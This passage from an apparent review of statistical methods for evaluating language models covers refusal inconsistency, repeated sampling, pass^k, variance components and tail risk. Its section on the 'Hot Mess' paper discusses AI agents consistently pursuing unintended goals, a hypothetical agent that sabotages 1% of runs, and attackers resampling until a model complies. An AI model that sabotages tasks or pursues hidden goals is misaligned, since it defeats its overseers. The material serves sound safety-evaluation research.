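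The flip rate also depends on how answers are labelled. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, it fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, which is the share of requests with which a model complied fully in some runs but not in others. Copyright requests were the least consistent. For nine in ten of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 80% of the answers had the same label. (The counts by category add up to more inconsistent requests than Larsen reports for any of the models, so the exact share is doubtful unless the categories overlap.) Requests about self-harm almost always got the same label. Much of the inconsistency therefore concerns song lyrics and book passages, where it is less clear that a model should refuse, and the 24.9% figure does not mean that models flipped on a quarter of weapons requests.

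The average did not show how unsteady the labels were. Full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1, where the labels were least steady. Larsen suspects that answers at this temperature were sometimes too incoherent to help anyone.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of five repeats 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Using three answers raised the rate at temperature 1 to 94.8%. These rates slightly overstate how reliable small samples are, because Larsen compared the answers with a majority that included them. The majority is also a poor measure of safety, because a model that complies in two runs out of five counts as refusing, even though an attacker can ask again. Among the 454 pairs of model and request with at least one full compliance, Larsen estimates that the median attacker would need two tries.

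### What a hundred repeats add

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed an idea from engineers who stress electronic parts until they fail. Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as a conventional benchmark might require, and then 100 times at zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Broadwater treated every answer as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure $p$, so the expected number of failures in $Q$ queries is $Qp$.

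On the short test, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 repeats, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences in reliability.

Repetition can't fully explain the drop in Gemma's score, because the average of three answers per prompt has the same expected value as the average of a hundred. The short test gave full marks for a safe answer and half marks for one that neither refused outright nor did harm. Gemma scored 0.978 on that test, but the same marking gives it about 0.876 when applied to the labels from the long test. The difference is more than six times the standard error for 270 answers. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps how the models ran or how the judge scored them, and the paper doesn't identify it.

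In the long test, Gemma failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS when only harmful answers counted as failures. Adding answers that lacked a clear refusal raised the ratio to 11.4, and adding gibberish lowered it to 2.5, because most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8, so temperature zero is not always the safest setting.

Treating repeated answers as independent is an approximation, as Broadwater acknowledges. If a server fault affects several answers, a hundred repeats give less information than a hundred separate trials. Repeats are inexpensive, though. Broadwater puts the cost for 225 prompts, including the judge, at \$0.06 per model with three repeats and \$0.95 with fifty. Estimates changed little beyond 20 to 50 repeats, which is enough to measure failure rates of several per cent but far too few to measure a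 rate of one in ten thousand.

### The chance that every attempt succeeds

Some uses require a model to succeed every time. The measure pass^k is the chance that $k$ attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If attempts at task $i$ are independent and succeed with probability $s_i$, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{\,k}.$$

Two models can share an average success rate of 90% and differ widely on this measure.

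| | Average | All 8 attempts succeed | At least 1 of 8 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 0.90 | 0.43 | above 0.99 |
| Always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A mean success rate of $\bar s$ determines only a range for pass^k, from $\bar s^{\,k}$ when all tasks are equally hard to $\bar s$ when each task either always succeeds or always fails. For $k = 2$, pass^k exceeds $\bar s^{\,2}$ by exactly the between-context variance. A company that wants to hand whole categories of work to a model would prefer the second model, provided it can tell which tasks are in the failing tenth. If users can ask again, the first model is better, for the same reason as model A.

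Raising a task's observed success rate to the $k$th power overestimates pass^k on average. For a task with a true success rate of 90% that is run ten times, this estimate of pass^8 averages 0.55, while the correct value is 0.43. An unbiased estimate is the proportion of all possible sets of $k$ runs, chosen from the $n$ runs made, that contain only successes. If $c$ runs succeeded, that proportion is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

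### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Repeats can also show whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being "a hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal.

The paper divides a model's error on each question into two parts,

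$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer over many repeats, and variance is the scatter of single answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value near 1 means nearly all of its error comes from variation between its answers. Here the model is fixed and only the sampling and the prompt vary, whereas statisticians usually define bias and variance over retrained copies of a model.

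Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included the GPQA and MMLU multiple-choice questions, SWE-bench (real software bugs, with unit tests to check each repair), and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. For GPQA and MMLU, they put each question in ten prompts with different worked examples and sampled three answers to each prompt, for 30 samples in total. The variance on these two benchmarks therefore includes the effect of changing the examples as well as the sampling noise from repeating one input.

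Error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer on average, but those questions were also harder. To hold the question fixed, the researchers split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence and nearly the same accuracy. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer on the runs in which it is unsure. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget instead, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

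The results for model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the paper calls that trend noisy. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest questions.

Two other experiments showed a clearer rise with size or intelligence. In one, the researchers trained small networks, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance. The networks ran at temperature zero from 4,096 starting points, so the variance was between different inputs, not between repeats. The other was a survey, first published in 2023, in which five people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence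 and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

Averaging n answers from o4-mini divided the variance by n but did not change the bias, as theory predicts. Averaging works for questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

### What the measure implies about future failures

Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of advanced systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a large inference to draw from error-incoherence, which can rise simply because a model fails less often. If a model fails a unit test with probability $p$, the error is $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence is $1-p$. If a better model fails the test 10% of the time instead of 50%, its error-incoherence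 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while its total error falls by four fifths.

The same arithmetic makes rare but deliberate harm look incoherent. An agent that sabotages a task in 1% of runs, in the same way and for the same purpose each time, scores 0.99, which is almost wholly incoherent. The measure records whether failure recurs from run to run, but not whether the failing runs had anything in common.

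RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also objects to the ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely "incoherent" by this definition, and RobertM asks why that should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal would not stay the same across copies of the model or over time. But the experiments compared separate runs, and another reply on behalf of the researchers, beneath RobertM's post, conceded that they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript agree. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. An agent that steadily pursued one bad goal for a whole day and a different one the next could still score as incoherent.

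Measuring bias also requires a known target. The open-ended safety questions, where a misaligned goal might be expected to show, had no single correct answer, so the researchers reported only how widely the answers' embeddings were scattered. Where there is a correct answer, a consistent error may reflect ignorance rather than a wrong goal. RobertM makes this point about the small networks, which missed the minimum because they couldn't reach it, not because they tended to go elsewhere. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear and replied that a lack of ability could itself cause a tendency. Even so, a consistent error doesn't establish a wrong goal, since more training would be expected to fix ignorance but not necessarily a wrong goal.

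Sohl-Dickstein points out that error-incoherence rose robustly with model size in two of three settings. But those two are the survey and the small networks, and the third, the only one to use real language models, gave mixed results. The arithmetic above could also produce some of the rise on hard questions, since larger models make fewer errors there. The result for length is stronger. Longer questions had higher error rates, which on a single test would lower error-incoherence, but it rose. Even RobertM accepts that the paper could honestly have reported this result.

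The two sides disagree most about extrapolation. The paper argues that systems which reliably optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small part of all possible systems. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agrees that training can produce such properties, but notes that developers train models to make fewer errors and put no real pressure on how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance. He expects measured trends to predict the failures of far more capable systems better than thought experiments do. He also excludes models trained towards a badly chosen goal, where the paper expects bias to dominate as ability grows.

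Two further LessWrong posts question what the data can support. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible hypothesis independent of the tested models would fit the same results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about length but argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The researchers have since revised their blog post, which Sohl-Dickstein called hasty and in parts sloppy, to clarify that the measure covers only the share of error that comes from variance.

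An evaluation is more useful when it reports bias and variance separately, alongside the total error, because retries and votes reduce only variance. Finding out whether the failures serve a common purpose requires reading the failed runs.

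## Splitting the variation by source

Repeating one input measures only one source of variation. A full evaluation also varies the questions, the wordings and often the judge, so its scores mix several sources. The usual error bar is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, which is correct only if the choice of questions is the only thing that could have differed.

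Researchers in educational testing had the same problem, because a pupil's essay mark depends on the topic and the examiner as well as on the pupil. Their solution, generalizability theory, dates from the early 1970s. It uses a small pilot to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation, then a formula to predict the error of a larger test from the number of questions, wordings and judges.

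### A crossed pilot

A crossed pilot tests every item with every wording, judge and repeat. An item is the underlying question or task, so one item in one wording makes one context. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) suggests at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats with a single judge, which takes at least 450 calls. Crossing lets us separate the sources of variation. If one wording is used only with the easy items, later analysis cannot separate the effect of the wording on the score from that of the items.

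With three wordings, you can detect a large effect of wording but can't measure it precisely. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from three values runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times it. With five values, it runs from about a third of the estimate to about eight times it. Adding items or repeats doesn't fix this, so predictions from a pilot with few wordings or judges are rough.

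Each repeat also has to be a new response, not a stored copy. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent judges the same requests several times through a gateway that stored earlier responses. At first, 99.8% of the repeats came back as byte-identical copies, so the variation between repeats appeared to be zero. Anand noticed only because the log recorded an identifier for each response.

### The mixed model

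Let $y_{iwjr}$ be the score for item $i$ in wording $w$ from judge $j$ on repeat $r$, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A mixed model splits it into

$$y_{iwjr} = \mu + a_i + b_w + c_j + (ab)_{iw} + (ac)_{ij} + (bc)_{wj} + e_{iwjr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $a_i$, $b_w$ and $c_j$ are the amounts by which item $i$, wording $w$ and judge $j$ raise or lower the score on average. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(ac)_{ij}$ is far from zero when a judge is unusually strict about one item but not about the others. The residual $e_{iwjr}$ is what is left, mainly the variation between repeats.

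The model is called "mixed" because it combines a fixed unknown number, $\mu$, with random terms. Each kind of random term has mean zero and its own variance. These variances are called the variance components, and are written $\sigma_i^2$ for items, $\sigma_w^2$ for wordings, $\sigma_j^2$ for judges, $\sigma_{iw}^2$ for the item-by-wording interaction and so on. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the right-hand side of the model is `(1|item) + (1|wording) + (1|judge) + (1|item:wording) + (1|item:judge) + (1|wording:judge)`.

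Leaving out an important random term can change the conclusion. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits a related model to six language models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The analysis changed which claims about the ranking were believable, but only with the right random terms. The paper presents its own first attempt as an example of using the wrong ones.

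The statistical model also needs a term for groups of related items. Ten questions about the same passage carry less information than ten unrelated ones, because their results tend to be correlated. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such dependence among the items of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using results from more than 4,000 models. The standard correction divides the number of items by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. A thousand items in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 carry about as much information as 270 independent items. Including a random effect for the group in the statistical model makes this correction automatically.

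### Where context-specific failures appear

Suppose an evaluator tests a customer-service model on three requests in three wordings and finds these failure probabilities.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Password | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Delivery | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The model fails 30% of the time on average in every wording and on every request. Each request has one wording in which the model nearly always fails, but a chart of the averages by wording would be flat, and the evaluator might conclude that wording has no effect. All of this variation is in the item-by-wording interaction, which for a single cell is its failure rate minus its row and column means, plus the overall mean. For the refund request in the first wording, that is $0.9 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$.

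Hua and colleagues found a milder case on GPQA, where the average stayed fairly steady even though many answers changed. A study that reports only the main effect of wording would miss such changes.

An evaluator needs repeated runs of each cell to separate the interaction from chance. With one run per cell, the residual includes both failures caused by the combination and failures caused by sampling. With five runs per cell, an evaluator can list the worst cells but should rerun them before trusting the result. If all 90 cells of a pilot (30 items in three wordings) had the same 10% failure probability, there would still be a better than even chance that at least one cell failed three or more times out of five.

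### Predicting the error of a larger test

Once the pilot has supplied the components, the variance of the mean score in a crossed test with $n_i$ items, $n_w$ wordings, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ repeats is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{iw}^2}{n_i n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{ij}^2}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{wj}^2}{n_w n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_w n_j n_r}.$$

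The square root of this variance is the standard error. Each component shrinks only as the numbers in its denominator grow, so adding items does not reduce the wording term or the judge term.

Take component variances of 0.04 for items, 0.001 for wordings, 0.002 for judges and 0.1 for the residual, and ignore the interactions. The total of 0.143 is what a yes-or-no score with a failure rate of about 17% would have. With 1,000 items, one wording, one judge and one run,

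$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{0.04}{1000} + 0.001 + 0.002 + \frac{0.1}{1000} = 0.00314,$$

and the standard error is 0.056. The usual method sees only the scatter between items, which is $0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14$, divides it by 1,000 and reports a standard error of 0.012. The evaluator would publish a failure rate of 17% give or take 2 points when it should be 17% give or take 11.

| Design | Scored answers | Standard error |
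|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one wording, one judge | 1,000 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 items, one wording, one judge | 10,000 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 items, five wordings, three judges, crossed | 15,000 | 0.030 |
| 200 items, five wordings, three judges, crossed | 3,000 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 items, five wordings and three judges in rotation | 1,000 | 0.032 |

Using ten times as many items barely improves the estimate, and it makes the usual error bar more misleading, because the bar shrinks while the error from using only one wording and one judge remains. With these components and normally distributed effects, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean about 32% of the time at 1,000 items and about 11% of the time at 10,000.

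In the last row's design, each item gets only one wording and one judge, but the evaluator rotates through all the combinations across items, so the effects of the five wordings and three judges average out without extra runs. Because each item gets only one wording, this design can't measure the item-by-wording interaction. It suits a large final test that follows a crossed pilot.

An evaluator can't rely on the formula to find bad contexts, because the item-by-wording component, which contains the context-specific failures, hardly affects the precision of the mean. The formula divides this component by the number of items times the number of wordings. An interaction variance of 0.02, twenty times the wording variance, would raise the first standard error in the table only from 0.0560 to 0.0562.

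### Random samples and fixed choices

Before fitting the model, the evaluator has to decide for each factor whether the levels in the test are a sample from a larger population or the only ones that matter. Wordings are usually a sample, because users will write others. A judge may be either. In Messing's example, a safety team will use one model as its filter and needs to know how that model behaves, not how a committee would. The judge is then a fixed choice, and the judge term drops out of the error.

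Treating a factor as fixed makes the error bar smaller because the result then applies only to the levels of that factor that were tested. For the crossed test with 1,000 items, five wordings and three judges, the same data can give four different standard errors, depending on which factors are treated as fixed.

| The claim covers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Similar items, other wordings, other judges | 0.030 |
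| Similar items, other wordings, only these judges | 0.016 |
| Similar items, only these wordings and judges | 0.007 |
| Only these items, wordings and judges | 0.003 |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, centres on the distinction between two estimands, the quantities an evaluator is trying to estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that could have been used instead. The best estimate may be the same for both, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because a different draw of questions would have given a different score.

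The publication summarized in NIST's *New Report* compared methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. According to the summary, the usual error bar is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so one could claim that a model did better on the benchmark but not that it would do better on another test.

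NIST approves the usual error bar for generalized accuracy, which extends to other questions. The same error bar was nearly five times too small in the worked example because the example also extends to other wordings and judges.

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which adds up effects on the log-odds of a correct answer instead of on the score itself. This suits yes-or-no scores better and gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the other methods, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from variation within them. The models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about small tables, they were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions than they did when judging whether an argument is logically valid. Model B and model A differ in the same way.

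Many published intervals support only the narrowest claim, because they cover only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. Messing lists several benchmarks that report such intervals, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. Its published intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also allowed for other tasks and other scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

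There is a middle way for judges. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, treat a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$ judges as the whole population and ask how far the score from $K$ of them is likely to fall from the panel's average. The judge term becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_j^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1},$$

which reaches zero once every judge on the panel has taken part. They had five models answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10, and used the same five models as judges. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the estimated variances were 0.393 between conversations, zero between repeated answers, 0.427 between judges and 0.830 for the residual. If one judge picked at random scores all 80 conversations, the standard error is about 0.66 points. If the five judges take turns, 16 conversations each, it falls to about 0.12 for the same 80 verdicts.

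Rotating the judges also made the ranking steadier. With five verdicts per conversation, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of resampled tests when one judge did all the scoring, and in 20% when the judges took turns. But rotation removes only the differences between judges on the panel, so any errors they share remain.

### What the total evaluation error study found

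Messing calls the whole approach "total evaluation error" and tried it on several kinds of test. The one closest to safety work used 141 items from AILuminate, a benchmark covering hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. Three judges classified every item eight times under each combination of five wordings and three temperatures, which took 50,760 calls and cost about \$12.

The choice of judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the estimated mean, and the wording for under 0.5%. An earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, instead splits the variance of single verdicts and attributes 43.9% to the item-by-judge interaction, so the two percentages measure different things despite being close. Both versions show that the judges disagree, and the April version traces this to borderline cases where they differ over whether a refusal was adequate.

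Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only another 3%. Using fewer items and more judges at the original cost cut it by 9%. These reductions are predicted from the formula, not measured on new data.

All 50,760 calls appear to be judges' verdicts, so the small share for wording reflects changes to the judges' instructions, not to the requests sent to the tested model. It therefore doesn't show that models refuse harmful requests equally well however people phrase them. Messing also deliberately kept the wordings similar and regards the estimate as a lower bound.

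The percentages also depend on the scale. Messing treated the yes-or-no verdicts as ordinary numbers because the error formula has to add variances. With the same data, the item-by-judge share was 44% on that scale and 87% on the log-odds scale. The order of the components stayed the same, but the size of a share doesn't apply to a benchmark with a different failure rate.

Changing the scoring method can reorder them entirely. In another experiment, three judges rated political answers on a five-point scale of conservatism in one task and chose between two answers in the other. The tasks differed in more than the response format, so not all of the contrast in the table is due to the scale.

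| Share of variance | Five-point scale | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Judges | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Item by judge | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Residual | 9.1% | 31.4% |

Better precision is only useful if it brings the score closer to the truth, and there is less evidence that it does. On MMLU, which has an answer key, the recommended design halved the estimation error compared with a single wording at equal cost. But the pool had only 200 questions, and the single-wording design stopped improving when it ran out of them. In an audit of 50 answers about state institutions, Messing compared the judges with the majority vote of nine people. A single arbitrary combination of judge, wording and temperature agreed with the majority 77.7% of the time on average. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%, a difference of about one answer in 50.

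In the same audit, the configurations were most often wrong on the items where they disagreed most (a correlation of −0.68). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when the configurations split evenly on a verdict, half of them are wrong whatever the correct answer is. Disagreement is still an easy way to choose which items people should read.

The strongest support for the warning about error bars comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Messing had judges score 4,676 of these comparisons and drew samples of different sizes. Nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Coverage stayed at 95% or above for intervals that also accounted for the other sources of variation. Messing contracts for MLCommons,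 which publishes AILuminate and paid for the work.

### When more items stop helping

Comparing systems changes which variance terms matter. If a judge marks every system half a point too low, the half point cancels. But a judge who favours one system more than other judges do distorts the comparison. Anand measured this system-by-judge interaction, $\sigma_{sj}^2$, in 350,000 judgments.

The measure of success is a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between systems. Researchers conventionally ask for 0.8. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the real differences, then with one judge and an unlimited number of items the coefficient approaches

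$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}.$$

Adding more items cannot raise it further. The algebra was already standard in educational testing, and Anand adds an estimate of how high the limit is. In the main study, up to nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models in three prompt configurations each) from 0 to 5 on items from three public benchmarks. Three of the judges were included as probes, among them a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, so Anand also gives results for the six current judges alone.

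| | Limit, six current judges | Limit, all nine | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items (six / nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 | 5 / 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 | 3 / 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 | 1 / 2 |

With current judges, only MT-Bench falls short, and that result is uncertain because its interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87. The limit exists whenever judges disagree about systems, but it isn't always low enough to matter.

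Changing the scoring helped more than adding judges. On the same MT-Bench prompts, replacing the general 0-to-5 scale with the benchmark's own instructions, which use a 10-point scale and some reference answers, raised the limit from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. When judges chose between a system's answer and a fixed baseline, the limit rose to 0.986, though with only 11 systems. This is compatible with Messing's finding that choosing between two answers increased disagreement, because Messing measured how verdicts on items vary, while Anand measured whether judges agree on which systems are better. Judges can agree on that while differing on many single items. Choosing between two answers also introduced a new error, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

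Anand then collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. Their median, converted to the 0-to-5 scale, was 0.17 points, and all were below the 0.54 points that one judge could reliably detect with the benchmark's 80 items. That threshold applies to claims about judges in general. A paper could instead claim only that one named judge prefers its system, though few readers care about a claim that narrow. In that case $\sigma_{sj}^2$ would not count as error, and a smaller difference may be real.

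### What variance components leave out

All these calculations estimate the precision of an average over contexts like those in the test. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech. Its estimates can be very precise, but they don't measure anything about coded hate speech.

The calculations also assume that the variants are exchangeable, meaning that all are draws from the same population and none is special. On MMLU, one of Messing's five wordings was missing the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many answers before the model had given one. Messing excluded that wording. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the wording-related share of the variance of the mean to 70%. Among the ordinary wordings, the main effect of wording was under 1% of the variance of single scores. An average over one broken variant and four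 good ones describes neither kind, and a variance component computed from all five doesn't predict how a sixth would behave. Reporting an unusual variant separately is more informative.

Even with exchangeable variants, a small variance component can include a rare severe failure. A between-context variance of 0.001 could mean that the failure probability varies by about 3 percentage points either way across contexts. It could also mean that the model always fails in one context out of a thousand and never in the rest, since $0.001 \times 0.999$ is about 0.001. Either case would make up 0.7% of the total variance in the worked example, so an evaluator who spends the budget on the largest components would ignore both.

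A pilot of 30 items in three wordings covers 90 contexts, so it would miss a failure of the second kind about 91% of the time. If it did detect one, the fitted mixed model would pull that cell's extreme estimate towards the average, most strongly if the cell had few repeats. The raw counts for each cell are therefore worth reading alongside the fitted components.

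## Measuring the tail and the worst case

A small variance component can include a rare context in which the model always fails, so evaluators also need statistics for the bad end of the distribution. Let $Q(\beta)$ be the $\beta$-quantile of the failure probabilities, the smallest value that at least a share $\beta$ of contexts do not exceed. The tail average over the worst share $s$ of contexts is

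$$\text{CVaR} = \frac{1}{s}\int_{1-s}^{1} Q(u)\,du.$$

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance, where the quantile itself is called the value at risk. The range is the highest failure probability minus the lowest, and the worst of $k$ is the highest failure probability among $k$ contexts. The table gives each measure for models A and B from the opening example, where A fails 1% of the time in each of the 1,000 contexts and B always fails in ten of them.

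| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Range | 0 | 1 |
| Worst of 10 random contexts, on average | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Worst of 100 random contexts, on average | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 99% quantile | 0.01 | 0 |
| Tail average, worst 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Tail average, worst 10% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Share of contexts above 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Share of contexts above 0.005 | 1 | 0.01 |

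B looks perfect at the 99% quantile, because exactly 990 of its contexts never fail, but at 99.1% the quantile jumps to 1. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer the tail average because a quantile doesn't measure how bad behaviour gets beyond it. The tail average still depends on $s$, the share above a threshold depends on the threshold, and the worst of $k$ depends on $k$, so none means much without that number.

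These measures have to be computed from failure probabilities, which requires repeated answers in each context. With one yes-or-no answer per context, the tail average is the overall failure rate divided by $s$, up to a maximum of 1. The worst 1% of answers are then all failures for both A and B.

### Global and local variance

An evaluator who tests several wordings of each item can find the wording that scores worst overall or measure how much a single item's score changes with its wording. Sadrieh (2026) studies these with measures called global and local variance in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. Sadrieh measures global variance by averaging each wording's score over all items and comparing the best and worst wordings, and local variance by computing the variance across wordings for each item and averaging it over items. In the mixed model, global variance is the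 wording component, while local variance also includes the item-by-wording interaction and any noise between repeats.

Let $s_{jl}$ be the score of item $j$ in wording $l$. The two spans are

$$\text{global span} = \max_l \overline{s}_{\cdot l} - \min_l \overline{s}_{\cdot l}, \qquad \text{local span} = \overline{\max_l s_{jl} - \min_l s_{jl}},$$

where the bars are averages over items. The global span can't exceed the local one, and the interaction fraction is 1 minus their ratio. For the three customer-service requests in the previous section, the global span is 0, the local span is 0.9 and the interaction fraction is 1.

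Sadrieh measured the fraction on 11 datasets with 5 to 15 human-written templates each, using four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters after various kinds of fine-tuning. The fraction averaged 54%. It was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, because a few templates did badly on nearly every item, and over 70% on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. So on most of these datasets, comparing the best and worst templates would miss much of the variation in individual items.

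But a high fraction doesn't show that particular wordings suit particular items. If a model guessed among three answers and made a new guess for every wording, nearly every item would be right in some wordings and wrong in others, the template averages would hardly differ, and the fraction would be close to 1. The measured fraction was lower for the larger model in each family (53% against 57% for Llama, 41% against 66% for Qwen), as we would expect if larger models guess less. The scores also measured overlap with a reference text, so part of the local movement may come from how the model phrased its answer.

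Another weakness of local variance is that an item the model gets wrong in every wording has zero variance and makes the model look stable. Sadrieh therefore also reports the variance over only the items that the model solves in at least one wording.

### The worst of eleven wordings

The best-known figures on worst wordings come from Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each query in a small set of everyday requests, and people checked and corrected the paraphrases. Seven models answered each original query and its ten paraphrases. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with its own answer to the query and estimated the chance that the tested model's answer was better. For each query, they took a model's lowest, highest and mean score over the eleven wordings, then averaged each of these over all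 queries.

Llama-2-70B-chat had a mean score of 29.2, a worst of 9.4 and a best of 54.9. In one example, a smaller Llama model was asked whether an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam, and its answer scored 0.99. When the question was paraphrased, the model reversed its answer and the score fell to 0.0005.

The 9.4 combines the scores from each query's worst paraphrase, which may be the third for one query and the eighth for another, so it is the score of a user who is unlucky on every query. Sadrieh cites this work as an example of the global measure, but it takes each query's own minimum, which makes it a local measure.

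The measured gap of 45.5 points also includes sampling noise, which can't be removed because the paper gives no repeats, sampling settings or error bars. The average standard deviation across the eleven wordings was 15.6 points. Eleven independent draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation span just under 50 points on average, slightly more than the measured gap. The gap therefore adds almost no information to the standard deviation, which mixes the effect of wording with the variation between repeated answers. If half of the variance came from variation between repeated answers, the gap due to wording would be about 32 points, and if three quarters did, it would be about 23.

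The gap also grows with the number of wordings. Cao and colleagues recomputed it for smaller sets and found 16.3 points for two wordings, 33.6 for five and 45.5 for eleven. Independent normal draws with a standard deviation of 14.4 would produce average gaps of 16.2, 33.5 and 45.7 points. The eleventh wording still lowered the worst score by more than half a point, although the paper describes the scores as levelling off.

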